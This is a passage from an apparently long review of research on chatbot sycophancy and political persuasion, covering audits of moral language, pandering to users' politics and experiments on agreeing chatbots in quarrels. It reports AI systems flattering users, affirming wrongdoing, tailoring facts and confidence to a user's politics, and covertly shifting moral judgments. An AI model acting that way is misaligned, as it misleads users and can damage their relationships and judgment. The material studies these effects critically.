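| dignity | 60 | 9 |
| exploit | 24 | 3 |
| love | 9 | 30 |
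| racism | 3 | 9 |

Claude's arguments made up 672 of the responses and human arguments only 522, which explains a little of the gap in counts of words like "suffering". Every word count that Carrasco-Farré lists is a multiple of three, probably because three people read each argument and it was counted once per reader. If so, the true number of arguments is a third as large and the differences are less certain, although the overall difference in moral words is probably still large enough to be reliable.

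The arguments did not differ in sentiment, averaging 1.00 for Claude and 0.98 for people. But this score subtracts negative words from positive ones, so an argument that contains both "wonderful" and "horrific" can score the same as one that contains neither. Carrasco-Farré also counted moral words and emotional words separately, while Brady and colleagues counted words that are both, such as "shameful". The result therefore shows that Claude moralized more, but not whether it used more of these words.

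Emotional language is not necessarily angry. *AI Argues Differently* (2025) examined LLM-written comments for a Reddit debate forum and found them more emotionally intense than human comments, particularly in trust and anticipation. The LLM comments were also respectful and positive in tone.

In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) measured anger words separately. They had twelve models argue about issues such as the death penalty, abortion and illegal immigration. Some prompts asked for emotional arguments, some for rational ones, and some only for arguments that would change someone's mind. A program then calculated the percentage of words in categories such as anger, anxiety and sadness.

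Prompts for emotional arguments produced the most emotional language overall, but anger words were more common in the rational arguments than in the emotional ones. In most models, anger words were most common when the prompt didn't specify a style. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues interpret this as a default tendency toward anger.

The evidence that this holds for ordinary replies is weak, though it would be worrying if it did. The prompts for emotional and rational arguments described the reader's gender and personality, while the plain prompt did not, so the prompts differed in more than style. As with tweets, a word count can't show who is angry at whom. All three prompts also told the model to persuade someone, which most users never ask it to do.

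### Replies to ordinary questions

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied what chatbots do when nobody asks them to persuade. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, including one about politics, and turned each into a one-sentence question. An LLM then played the user in 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told the model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it minimal instructions in others. Another LLM checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

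Without instructions to persuade, the models appealed to logic in 68.9 percent of replies, and in 75.9 percent of those about politics. The next most common persuasion technique was framing, or emphasizing the good or bad side of something, at 34.3 percent. Nearly every reply contained at least one technique, but this count includes replies that simply gave a reason, since that counts as an appeal to logic.

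The researchers also checked 372 of the most upvoted Reddit comments on the same posts. These appealed to logic only 22.6 percent of the time. Appeals to negative emotions were 10.3 percentage points more common in the comments than in the models' replies, and only the comments contained threats. People who ask a chatbot instead of a forum therefore probably see fewer appeals to negative emotions. However, the figures combine all four forums, so they may not hold for politics alone. Negative emotions also include fear and guilt, so the difference doesn't measure outrage specifically, and the most upvoted comments may not be typical of the forums.

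The simulated users replied in 15 different styles, including arguing and emotional venting. The style made little difference to the techniques the models used, except that venting brought more encouragement and affirmation, so on this measure, at least, angry users did not get angry replies.

When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to persuade, the models appealed to logic even more often, but the share of replies that encouraged users to reflect fell 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7 percent. Studies that tell a model to persuade may therefore make chatbots look pushier than they usually are.

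An appeal to logic can still feed outrage. "The minister broke a law she wrote herself, so she should resign" is a logical argument that also blames someone and calls for punishment. The audit would put it in the same category as a dry explanation of how tariffs work.

### Replies that follow the user's politics

Chatbots have long tended to agree with political opinions. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) sent five early chatbots 333 opinions, adapted from tweets, on topics such as abortion, feminism and climate change. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios ranging from 1.6 to 6.2.

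A chatbot can agree with users in this way without being sycophantic. One that accepts climate science will agree with any user who calls climate change a threat. To detect sycophancy, researchers need to keep the question the same and change the user. Agência FAPESP describes a Brazilian study that did this with 21 models. Each model answered once without information about the user, once for a left-wing user and once for a right-wing user. All 21 shifted toward the user's side, though by different amounts.

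The reasons a model gives can also vary by user. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its moral justifications to the user's perceived identity. Such a model might defend the same border policy as compassionate to a liberal and as lawful to a conservative.

Chatbots can adapt to users' politics even when users don't state them. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had LLMs play users of varying politics who never named their ideology. These simulated users talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user's politics.

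*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots began pandering early in the conversations and did so most strongly with users who held extreme views. They sometimes encouraged users to act on their views in the real world. Of the paper's findings, this one bears most directly on outrage, because a user who believes officials stole an election may already want someone punished, and encouragement could strengthen that wish.

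The 60 to 90 percent figure measures how often chatbots moved toward the user, but not how far they moved. A chatbot that first says "there is no evidence of fraud" and later says "your concerns about fraud are understandable, but courts found no evidence" has moved toward the user without accepting the claim. The conversations were also simulated, and an LLM playing a committed partisan may stick to its role more consistently than a person would.

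Automated tests can also miss how a chatbot behaves in its own app, because researchers usually send their messages through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the API with ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface and found large differences. The comparison used 56 conversations of 20 turns each about disordered and conspiratorial thinking.

### What ChatGPT told voters before the midterms

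The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit conducted with real users. Princeton University researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent questions through each participant's own account rather than the API, so ChatGPT could use information it had stored about that person.

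The questions were about candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension sent each one twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers needed the repeats to measure how much answers differ by chance. Two LLMs then rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans) without knowing whether memory had been on.

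With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD toward the participant's own party. If the shift was the same for both parties, a Democrat and a Republican who asked the same question got answers about 0.2 SD further apart than they would have without memory. That is roughly a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale, a difference few readers would notice. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about whom to vote for.

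The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone. This is some evidence against the worry that chatbots that remember their users will use angrier language when discussing politics with them.

The effect of personalization could be larger than the study measured. Even with memory off, a model can often see a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison user was not anonymous. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves, in neutral terms. "How have the tariffs affected the country?" gives ChatGPT less to agree with than a question from someone who has just lost a business and blames the president. The Center for Information Technology Policy calls the analysis preliminary and says the numbers may change.

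### The Financial Times simulation

The best-known evidence that chatbots moderate political views is John Burn-Murdoch's simulation, which the Financial Times published in March 2026. According to the news site Hvylya, he used 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. Each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users. Half of these users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched users to chatbots using polling data on which partisans prefer which chatbot.

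All the chatbots nudged users away from the most extreme positions. Grok nudged them toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them toward the center-left. Most people moved slightly to one side, but hardliners on both sides ended up closer to the center. Burn-Murdoch also found that the chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism. These theories are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

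James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist, criticized the method in UnHerd (2026). By his account, the simulation did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new position as a weighted average:

new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Suppose a user is at 90 on a scale from 0 for the far left to 100 for the far right, and the chatbot's reply is at 60. The user's new position is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. Rosen-Birch objects that the 20 percent weight on the chatbot's reply is arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch cited a study in the journal *Science* to support it, but that study tested chatbots instructed to persuade people.

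This objection casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the *Science* study found that conversations with chatbots can influence people's political opinions, so some weight above zero is reasonable. With a weight of 5 percent instead of 20, the user would end up at 88.5, a much smaller move but still toward the center.

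A more serious problem is that the formula can't produce polarization through agreement. A weighted average always lies between its two inputs, so if the user is at 90 and the chatbot fully agrees, the user stays at 90. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that people can become more extreme when an AI agrees with them. The simulation rules out this effect by assumption, along with the possibility that people move away from a reply they dislike.

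Rosen-Birch is less convincing when he writes that the article completely ignores sycophancy. Burn-Murdoch reports that the chatbots still moderated hardliners when told the user's politics, and that he accounted for their tendency to agree. He did not address how that agreement might affect a real person. The simulation is therefore reasonable evidence of what chatbots write, but weak evidence of how they affect users.

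A larger audit in Sweden supports the claim about what chatbots write. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had six models write about 107 political issues before the country's 2026 election. The 77 writing tasks included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, and produced about 148,000 texts. The researchers classed each text as for, against or neutral on the issue and compared the results with the positions of the Swedish parties. Five of the models were usually near the middle, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

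However, a model can reach the political middle by writing balanced texts, as GPT mostly did in this audit. It can also do so by arguing firmly for the left on one issue and for the right on another, so that its positions average out. Someone who asked such a model about only one of those issues would get a one-sided answer.

### Pandering and moderating at the same time

The findings of Bisbee and colleagues and those of Burn-Murdoch can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other, because a single reply can pander to a user and still moderate the user's view. In the invented example below, a chatbot's position on an issue is 45 when it has no information about the user.

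| User | User's position | Reply without information about the user | Reply after the chatbot infers the user's politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| Far right | 90 | 45 | 60 |

The two users' own views are 80 points apart, and the chatbot's replies to them are 25 points apart. The chatbot panders to both users, because each gets a reply closer to their own view than a stranger would get. If it ignored their politics, their replies would be identical. The chatbot is also more moderate than either user. Bisbee and colleagues looked for pandering, and Burn-Murdoch looked for moderation.

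A chatbot could reject a conspiracy theory every time but do so more gently when the user seems to believe it. That would fit both Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots almost never endorse such theories and the finding that their confidence in the same facts varies with the user.

How a user talks about an issue may also affect the reply. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added emotions to moral situations without changing what anyone did. When the narrator expressed a negative emotion such as fear, models judged the same act to be less acceptable, and positive emotions had the opposite effect. The added emotions reversed up to 20 percent of yes-or-no verdicts, although more capable models were less susceptible. The test was not specifically about politics, but it suggests that a frightened user who asks about a protest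 could get a harsher verdict on the protesters than a calm user would. The Princeton audit could not show this effect because everyone sent the same neutral questions.

Long conversations also give a chatbot more chances to infer the user's views and defer to them. Pulipaka and colleagues found that most sycophantic failures came after the first reply. Audits based on a single question, like the one at Princeton, will therefore tend to detect less pandering than audits in which a committed partisan keeps talking.

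### Moderate positions in angry words

Most of these audits scored which side a reply took, but a reply can take a moderate position and still condemn people.

| Position | Calm wording (invented) | Condemning wording (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Congress could tighten border controls and let long-settled immigrants stay. | Congress could tighten border controls and let long-settled immigrants stay. Only cowards and bigots stand in the way. |
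| Far from the center | The government should deport everyone without legal status, because the law should apply to all. | The government should deport everyone without legal status. The politicians who let them in are traitors. |

An audit that scores only positions would rate both sentences in the top row as centrist and equally harmless. It would flag both sentences in the bottom row, although the calm one may do less to make a reader despise anyone. A chatbot could in principle pull its users toward the center while making them angrier at everyone outside it.

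OpenAI's own test of its models, presented in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), comes closer to measuring this. One kind of bias it tests for is "user escalation", which Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* describes as mirroring or amplifying the user's stance. The prompts ranged from neutral questions to deliberately provocative ones.

The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). The most common forms of bias were giving personal opinions, covering one side more fully than the other, and escalating the user's emotions with charged language. Poungpeth and colleagues found that the user's style made little difference, but they counted persuasive techniques, and an appeal to logic would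 be counted the same way even if the wording around it became angrier.

OpenAI's standard allows a model to "mirror the user's tone" as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral, as quoted in MediaPost. If a user writes furiously about a senator's vote, the model could reply in the same tone while describing the vote accurately and giving the senator's reasons. OpenAI's test might count such a reply as escalation, but an audit of political positions would not flag it.

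## Experiments in which chatbots agree with their users

After discussing a quarrel with a chatbot, people whose chatbot took their side are more convinced that they were right, and less willing to apologize, than people whose chatbot criticized them. Agreement may also make political opinions slightly more extreme, although the experiments have produced conflicting results. Researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots and question them afterwards, so these experiments measure effects on users, which audits do not. But their main outcomes were judgments, intentions and opinions, not anger or a wish to punish.

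### Feeling in the right after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues first audited 11 models, counting how often replies explicitly affirmed what a user had done or planned to do and leaving out replies with no clear position. The models affirmed the user in 51 percent of 2,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They also affirmed 47 percent of statements describing acts such as lying or forging a signature.

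The best-known result, that models affirm users 49 percent more often than people do, appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the forum's affirmation rate for the 2,000 posts was zero and a percentage increase over zero is undefined. If so, the models affirmed the asker about 87 percent of the time on general advice questions, compared with 39 percent for people.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this was unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The reply excuses the user but contains no criticism of the girlfriend.

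The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four r/AmITheAsshole posts and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that took one of these two positions. The agreeing chatbot affirmed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

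Afterwards, participants rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologizing, doing something to improve the situation or changing their own behavior. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Difference between agreeing and disapproving replies | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
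| Feeling in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

For real conflicts, the percentages imply that people rated their feeling of being in the right at about 5.2 on average after the agreeing chatbot and 4.2 after the disapproving one. The effects may be smaller than for imagined conflicts because people know more about their own quarrels and have often made up their minds.

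Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an agreeing one. Writing a message is closer to real behavior than giving a rating, although nobody received the messages.

People rated the agreeing replies, which made them less apologetic, 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeing chatbot 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

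### Being right and blaming someone else

Feeling in the right is related to the moral judgment in outrage, but it concerns the user's own conduct. A user who left a friend out of a weekend trip, for example, can decide that this was reasonable without thinking that the hurt friend did anything wrong. If the user refuses to apologize, it may be because they despise the friend or just because they see nothing to apologize for.

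The experiments also used conflicts in which the participant might be at fault, such as excluding a friend, whereas outrage usually begins with something another person did. If the friend had gone to the chatbot instead, an agreeing reply would have had to address the behavior of the person who excluded them, and might have had a different effect. In the experiments, agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, so there was less occasion to condemn anyone.

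Another difficulty is that Cheng and colleagues compared agreement only with disapproval, not with a neutral chatbot. If participants with real conflicts would have averaged 4.7 for feeling in the right after a neutral reply, half of the one-point difference would come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The researchers explain that a neutral comparison is hard to create because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

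Ibrahim and colleagues created a comparison reply for their experiments by having a model respond without instructions about which side to take, then remove any validating language. In their study of blame, replies that agreed with people did not make them blame the other person more than this comparison did, nor did they make people less likely to consider that person's perspective.

The two sets of results are compatible if agreement makes people surer of themselves without making them harsher toward others. They are also compatible if most of the effect on users' sense of being right came from the chatbot's disapproval rather than its agreement. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by comparing agreeing, neutral and disapproving chatbots and measuring how users judge both their own conduct and the other person's.

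### Tone, source and warning labels

In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues tested whether a warm tone makes a chatbot's agreement more persuasive. They wrote the replies in either a friendly, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no detectable difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

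In the other experiment with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the replies were identical. Participants rated the supposed human as more moral and honest, by 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 7, but a reply that agreed with them affected their judgment of the conflict about equally under either label. Each combination of reply and label had only about 200 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

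It seems from this result that people can feel justified by a chatbot's reply even when they know that no person wrote it. The experiment did not test whether they would also feel that others share their condemnation of a wrongdoer.

People notice excessive agreement when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. But noticing agreement may not be enough to resist it. Dan Jurafsky, senior author of the experiments on quarrels, told Stanford that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realize that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

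Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether telling people about the problem would help. All 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with the same agreeing chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the chat, which said one of three things:

- The chatbot was an AI.
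- The chatbot was an AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The same warning, plus a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The label that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two warnings about agreement lowered trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 SD and the wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.15 SD. But neither warning reliably made people less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

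The researchers conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot but don't protect them from it. The evidence for this is stronger for willingness to repair than for feeling in the right. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 SD was the smallest effect worth detecting. The results for the longer warning rule out an improvement of that size in willingness to repair. But the margin of error for feeling in the right includes a reduction of up to 0.20 SD, so the warning could have had a small but worthwhile effect.

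The warnings did not change how understood and cared for participants felt. The researchers suggest that agreement may influence people more through these feelings than through deliberate trust. In a similar experiment they mention, warnings did not reduce overconfidence after political discussions with a sycophantic chatbot.

### Changing the replies instead

Developers can also make a chatbot agree less. *Ask don't tell*, by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, examines how the wording of a user's message affects sycophancy. According to Fortune (2026), the study found that a chatbot is less likely to be sycophantic if, before answering, it turns the user's statement into a question, such as changing "My friend is punishing me for one weekend" to "Is my friend punishing me for one weekend?" Stanford reports that an even simpler method, making the model begin its reply with "wait a minute", makes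 its answer more critical.

These methods change what chatbots write, but the reports give no results on whether users became more willing to apologize or less angry. A critical answer could annoy a user who came for sympathy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could instead include several perspectives in a reply or ask users questions that help them think the situation through.

People in the experiments on quarrels trusted the agreeing chatbot more, so a company might worry that less agreement would drive users away. But those experiments compared only affirmation and disapproval. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) compared five kinds of reply to conflicts at work or in private life: critical, neutral, mildly supportive, strongly approving and effusively flattering. About 500 people rated replies to each type of conflict.

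Trust and perceived competence rose with agreement up to a point and then fell. A less flattering chatbot could therefore be trusted more than the most agreeable one. However, participants read replies to other people's conflicts, and someone in a quarrel may want more support than an onlooker would.

### Stronger opinions about politics

Steve Rathje and colleagues studied agreement about politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants, with a fairly even balance of Democrats and Republicans.

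| Experiment | Participants | Topics | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o |
| 2 | 1,019 | Abortion, immigration, universal healthcare | GPT-5 |
| 3 | 1,183 | Political topics, with or without facts from the chatbot | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini |

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, which had four groups. One group talked about gun control with a chatbot that the researchers had told to validate and affirm their views. Another talked to a chatbot that questioned their beliefs and offered other perspectives. A third used GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after the conversation.

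*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot that agreed with users increased their attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot that disagreed reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small, but they came from one brief conversation, and a person can have many such conversations.

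The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Most people use chatbots without telling them to agree, so the experiments with agreeing chatbots show what strong agreement can do but are only indirect evidence about everyday use.

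Participants enjoyed talking to the agreeing chatbots more and chose them over the disagreeing ones. They considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. Agreement also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

These outcomes are less closely related to outrage than feeling in the right is, because people can calmly hold extreme views or be certain of their views. The higher self-ratings could matter if people who feel morally superior condemn others more readily, but people in these experiments compared themselves with the average person, not with their political opponents.

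### One-sided facts or validation

An agreeing chatbot can tell users that they are thoughtful and right, and it can also give them facts that support their side. The third experiment separated the two. Some agreeing chatbots provided facts, and others only validated the user. Likewise, some disagreeing chatbots challenged people with facts, and others challenged them without facts.

If a user wanted stricter gun laws, for example, the validating chatbot would say that this concern makes sense and that the user has clearly thought hard about it. The chatbot with facts would describe studies in which stricter laws reduced deaths and leave out those that found no effect.

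People who received facts ended up with more extreme attitudes when the chatbot agreed with them than when it disagreed. Iyer reports no such difference among people who received no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove enjoyment. Batista and Griffiths similarly found that people grow more confident when a chatbot shows them only examples that fit their guess.

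The comparison has the same weakness as the one between affirmation and disapproval. Facts from the agreeing chatbot may have made people more extreme, but facts from the disagreeing chatbot may also have made people more moderate, and either effect would produce a gap between the two groups. The test is therefore better evidence that facts matter than that the agreeing chatbot's facts caused the whole gap.

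The experiment did not test whether the result applies to grievances. If it does, someone angry at an employer would be at greater risk from a reply that lists every labor law the employer may have broken and none of the exceptions than from one that praises the user.

### An experiment in which agreement did not strengthen views

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people that seems to contradict these findings. Some participants had conversations with GPT-4 that were meant to strengthen their views on political issues, others had conversations meant to weaken them, and the rest talked with it about something nonpolitical. The experiment found that the conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, but found no evidence that they increased it.

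Sevi and Mekik's *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It* appears to describe the same experiment, using data from 1,293 people who took part in both surveys. Each conversation had three rounds and concerned global affairs, the economy, housing, immigration, or social and environmental issues. GPT-4 reduced confidence by about 4 percentage points on average, and the effect persisted 10 to 21 days later. In this paper they draw a milder conclusion, that GPT-4 reduced confidence more reliably than it strengthened it, which leaves room for a small strengthening effect.

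The experiments consistently show that a chatbot can make people less sure by disagreeing with them, but their results conflict on whether agreement makes people surer. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, certainty about an attitude rose by 4.04 points after people talked with an agreeing chatbot. Measuring confidence in a belief instead doesn't explain the conflict, because the two measures are nearly the same.

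The chatbots' instructions may explain some of it. A chatbot told to "strengthen" a view may sound as if it is trying to persuade, while one told to validate and affirm may sound more sympathetic. People who sense an attempt to persuade them may resist, even when they agree. But validation alone did not seem to make users' views more extreme in the third experiment, so a friendlier manner is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

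The number of new facts the chatbots supplied is a more promising explanation. GPT-4 is older than the models in the other experiments, and three rounds may have given it little time to tell participants anything new. The topic may also matter, because gun control and abortion each have two well-known sides with readily available evidence, while a view about housing may be harder to support with a list of facts. Researchers could test this explanation by counting the new supporting facts in the conversations from both projects and checking whether people who received more of them became more certain.

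Confidence may also have had less room to rise than to fall. Someone who starts at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 can gain at most 10 points but can lose 90. If participants were already very confident about the issues they discussed, the experiment would detect a drop in confidence more easily than a rise. This would be a limit of the measure, and it would also mean that agreement could do little to make the most committed users more confident.

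### Turning to other people afterwards

A chatbot that agrees with users about a quarrel could also affect them by changing how they approach their friends, who may disagree with their account. Ibrahim and colleagues studied this in experiments between January and April 2026, all with versions of GPT-4o.

In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeing or a neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice. Those who had used the agreeing chatbot expected that making this person understand them would take more effort (by 0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (by 0.26 SD). Both effects were somewhat larger when the other person was a friend or relative than in the sample as a whole.

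The study covered one conversation, and the researchers measured the effort people expected, not the effort a real conversation took. Talking to a friend might have been easier than they expected.

The longer experiment lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people. Some used no chatbot, while the others had 12 conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. The researchers chose topics in which uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

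People still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale in the agreeing group than in the neutral group. People also felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot but only 0.13 points with the agreeing one. The agreeing group was 0.20 SD less satisfied with real-life interactions, but did not spend less time with others.

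The researchers suspected that people might be less satisfied because the chatbot had turned them against whoever they were quarreling with. They ran the study of blame to test this idea, and the results did not support it. They instead suggest that people compared the effortless understanding they got from the chatbot with what they got from others. The three-week experiment did not measure anger at a particular person, so blame might still build up gradually over several conversations.

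The one weak hint of such a change is that people in the agreeing group tended to rate themselves more favorably than the specific people in their lives, by 0.11 SD, but this could easily be chance. The result would be worth testing with more people, because looking down on someone is closer to contempt than being dissatisfied with a conversation is.

The effect on outrage also depends on what the user's friends would have said. A user who feels they have talked enough about a quarrel may not go to a friend, who might have pointed out the user's part in it or might have called the other person a monster.

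### Experiments that measured emotion

Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how they felt after each conversation in the three-week experiment. People whose chatbot agreed with them felt better afterwards than people in the other groups, but the groups' emotional well-being did not differ over the whole study. Feeling better doesn't rule out outrage, because a user may, for example, be pleased that the chatbot sided with them and still want their brother to suffer for what he did.

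*How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026) measured negative emotions more directly. 380 adults in Guangzhou, China, recalled a recent event that had left them feeling, for example, frustrated, misunderstood or excluded. They then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-5.5, which acknowledged the emotion in every case. For half of them, it also suggested another way to see the event and helped them choose something to do about it. For the others, it repeatedly reassured them and encouraged them to come back for comfort.

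Negative emotions fell substantially in both groups, by about the same amount. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so some of the drop may be because bad feelings fade after people stop thinking about what caused them.

The groups differed more when participants later faced another upsetting situation without the chatbot. They read about a setback, wrote down how they would interpret and handle it, and rated their emotions before and after writing. Those whose chatbot had offered another interpretation had a larger drop in negative emotions, by 0.28 points on a 7-point scale. The group that got reassurance felt 1.01 points more need for the AI, which is unsurprising because the chatbot had encouraged them to return.

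Wang's scale measured how upset, distressed, anxious, disappointed, frustrated and sad people felt, but not how angry, disgusted or contemptuous. The chatbot also had no instructions to agree with users about who was at fault. In Chi and colleagues' terms, Wang tested soothing and reframing but not endorsement. A chatbot that said "he did this to hurt you" might have relieved the same sadness but left the person angrier.

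## Experiments in which chatbots try to change moral and political views

A chatbot instructed to change someone's mind often succeeds within minutes. In experiments, such chatbots have made people judge wrongdoing more harshly or more leniently and have moved their political opinions by several points out of 100, mostly with facts and calm arguments. But opinions hardly changed when a chatbot inserted its arguments into eight weeks of ordinary use. Most of these chatbots argued against what the user already thought, so the experiments are better evidence of whether a chatbot can talk people out of a view than of whether it can make an angry person angrier.

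### Stricter and more lenient judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring the moral judgment in outrage. In it, 53 young adults in Hong Kong read eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a man loudly telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful. For each scenario, they rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then gave both ratings again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the immorality rating. In the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs.

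If the participant's first rating of the act was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for instance by bringing up the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure they were under. If the first rating was below 5, it argued for strictness by pointing to foreseeable harm or to people the participant had overlooked.

| Average immorality rating (1–9) | Before the chat | After the chat | Two weeks later |
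|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot talked about something neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The researchers had told the chatbot to stay calm and avoid making accusations or taking sides. It therefore made people stricter without using the condemning language that critics of online outrage worry about.

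The effect on punishment was inconsistent. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the punishment people wanted rose from 3.23 to 4.25, but the increase was statistically significant only after two weeks, not right after the chat. Arguing for leniency had no significant effect on punishment. The researchers suggest this is because they told the chatbot to change only the immorality ratings. A person can also start to see the manager's favoritism as worse and still think a reprimand is enough.

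Participants rated the persuading chatbot and the neutral one as equally likable and convincing, and the researchers infer that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. That inference is shaky, because someone might notice that a chatbot is steering them and still find it as convincing as a neutral one.

### Ratings that drift by themselves

The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way even without a chatbot. Suppose someone's settled opinion of the manager is a 7, but on any given day they might answer 6, 7 or 8. If they first answer 8, their next answer will probably be lower. This effect, called regression to the mean, would lower the high ratings and raise the low ones, just as persuasion would.

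The neutral conversations alone don't rule this out. Ratings in that group started at an average of 5.58, close to the middle, because the group mixed high and low ratings. Any upward and downward drift would largely cancel out.

In response, the researchers split the neutral scenarios into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Immediately after the chat, ratings had changed only for the scenarios the chatbot had argued about. This is a good answer for the immediate effect, although the result for leniency was only just statistically significant.

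The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. By the two-week follow-up, high ratings in the neutral group had fallen too, while those the chatbot had already lowered had barely changed. The researchers conclude that persuasion lasted and that drift affected only the neutral group. But if high ratings fall within two weeks anyway, some of the lower ratings at follow-up would have occurred without the chatbot. Measuring how much of the effect lasted would require comparing the whole two-week change between scenarios with similar first ratings.

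### Rules and consequences

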